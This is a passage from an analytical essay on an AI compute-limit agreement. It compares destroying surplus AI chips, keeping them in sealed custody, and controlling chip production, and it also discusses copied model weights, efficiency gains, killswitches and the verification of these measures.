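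Hidden chips weaken the case for destruction. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Watching a state destroy 100,000 declared chips will not reassure the other parties much if they cannot tell whether it has another 100,000 hidden. Custody has the same problem, because inspectors can seal only the chips they know about.

### The case for custody under binding rules

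1. Governments may later find safe uses for surplus chips or decide that the limits were too strict.
2. They can return stored chips to use, but not destroyed ones.
3. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is sealed and switched off more easily than they can find out what a working chip is calculating.
4. Under binding rules, the owner cannot take the chips back without the other main parties' consent.
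5. Breaking the seals would be an obvious violation, and other governments would have time to respond.
6. Custody therefore gives enough assurance without permanently losing the chips.

The third premise is plausible because the technology is familiar. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. The draft agreement could also satisfy the fourth premise. The technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions, so neither could lawfully take back its own chips without the other's agreement.

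The fifth premise is the most doubtful. In the invented example, a government that seized its chips would need a month to reinstall them and 100 days to complete the large training run. Others would have about 130 days to notice, agree on what had happened and act. But the government would exceed the limit of 10^24 within hours of restarting, so others would have little more than the first month to prevent a smaller violation.

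Physical measures could strengthen custody. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two governments could install "mutual killswitches" that would let either permanently shut off the other's chips. They also suggest placing important infrastructure in third countries, where the authorities could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys a chip when it detects tampering. They think developers could design and test one version of the wider system in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

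Killswitches would leave the chips usable while the parties kept to the agreement, but would destroy them if anyone tried to seize them. This combines legal and physical irreversibility, and may be the best form of custody if the devices work, though that is an inference. Governments may not like the devices, because a killswitch that enforces the agreement could also be used in an unrelated dispute to shut down a rival's hospitals or banks if they relied on the same chips. Fitting the switches only to surplus chips would avoid most of that danger.

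### The case that production matters more

1. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so the present stock will lose its importance whether or not anyone destroys it.
2. Working factories can soon make more chips than an agreement removes. At the invented rate of 10,000 a month, they would make 360,000 in three years.
3. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a state would find it hard to build new ones secretly.
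4. Control of the factories therefore decides how many chips states will have in future.
5. It matters more than what happens to today's surplus.

This argument is convincing over several years but much weaker for the first months of an agreement, because a state with 100,000 chips in a warehouse does not need a factory. Scher and colleagues reject plans that would monitor only new chips, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

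The third premise may also become less true. China is trying to build its own supply chain, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. Wasil and colleagues list making chips locally and using older chips as ways to evade import checks. To counter this, the draft would ban research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. It would also require both the United States and China to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment, because a country might otherwise join, build an industry and then leave.

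Stopping production of AI chips would not create much institutional irreversibility. Some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips, which would keep much of the workforce and equipment in place. Civil nuclear plants similarly preserve weapons-related skills. To lose the capability, states would have to close much of the advanced chip industry, which would cost far more than giving up AI chips.

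Together, the three arguments suggest that the agreement would need physical irreversibility for some chips and legal irreversibility for the others and for the factories. The parties would need to control production first, because otherwise destroying chips would delay a state by only months. They should then destroy surplus chips that they cannot guard reliably or do not expect to need. They could keep the rest in custody, under rules that require both main parties to approve any release. This combination is an inference from the arguments and the invented example, and none of the papers proposes it in this form.

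### Software can be copied

Destroying chips does not destroy the models that developers trained on them. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. Many of these models' weights are publicly available, so anyone can keep a copy. The draft therefore limits further training of these models to 10^23 operations instead of trying to recall them.

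A copied model still needs chips to run, but relatively few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor virtually all the relevant groups of chips to be highly confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research. Removing surplus chips can therefore make it harder to train new models, but it cannot reliably prevent people from using existing ones.

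Better training methods are a greater problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, it would fall by a factor of 243. A level of ability that now takes 10^24 operations would then take about 4 × 10^21, which a state could perform on 16 H100s in about a week. The draft would not require approval for a run that small or monitoring of so few chips, so it also restricts research into AI methods.

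A state that learns to design better warheads still needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, for each simple weapon. Better software, however, could reduce the number of chips an AI developer needs almost without limit. Removing chips irreversibly would therefore lose much of its effect unless the research limits also held.

Some of the knowledge behind AI may be easier to lose than the software. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. If that is right, dispersing these people could slow a project considerably. But many others have closely related skills and could learn from published research and code, so an AI project would probably recover sooner than a weapons program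 that had lost its warhead designers.

### The civil value of the chips

At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion. Destroying them would also deprive people of whatever the chips could have done, such as helping with medical research. But chips in custody do no useful work either, so concern about waste supports monitored use more than custody.

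Diluted uranium kept its civil value, and the closest equivalent for chips is to slow the connections between them. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so chips with slow connections can run existing models but are inefficient at training new ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Undoing dilution takes an enrichment plant, but a state could speed up the chips' connections with only faster cables and switches, so inspectors would have to stay.

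A sensible rule would keep chips working where inspectors can confirm that they are running only permitted tasks, and treat chips as surplus only where inspectors cannot confirm this. Destroying surplus chips would then do less harm to civilian users, since those chips would otherwise have to stay switched off.

### Limits that the parties can lift

Some governments might accept strict limits now only if they could relax them once they understood the risks better. Scher and colleagues also want the restrictions to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and broad agreement that the solutions work.

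Destroying surplus chips is compatible with this aim, because irreversibly removing particular chips does not irreversibly limit AI development. The parties could destroy 100,000 chips, decide five years later that larger training runs were safe, and make new ones. Replacing them all would be expensive and, at the invented rate of 10,000 a month, would take ten months, but the parties would not be bound to the limit forever. Norway and the United Kingdom make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons.

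Dismantling the chip industry would be much harder to reconcile with limits that the parties can lift. If rebuilding it took a decade, as Scher and colleagues think possible, the limit on AI would in practice last at least that long after everyone wanted to end it. Dismantling would do the most to prevent a government from breaking the agreement, but also the most to prevent all the parties from changing it together. Keeping factories open under joint monitoring and a production cap is a reasonable compromise, though a government that seized a working factory could restart production sooner than one that had to rebuild it. This conclusion is also an inference, though the draft's provisions on production are consistent with it.

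The draft's voting rules would also make its limits difficult to lift. The United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change, so either could keep the restrictions in place after the other decided they were unnecessary. The dissatisfied government could leave only by giving up its chips. Each government would therefore need considerable trust in the other before joining.

That trust is lacking. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Governments with these priorities might still agree to destroy some surplus chips if their factories could soon replace them. Such a deal would be irreversible for the chips destroyed, as Russia's uranium sale was for the uranium sold, but it would do little to limit AI development.
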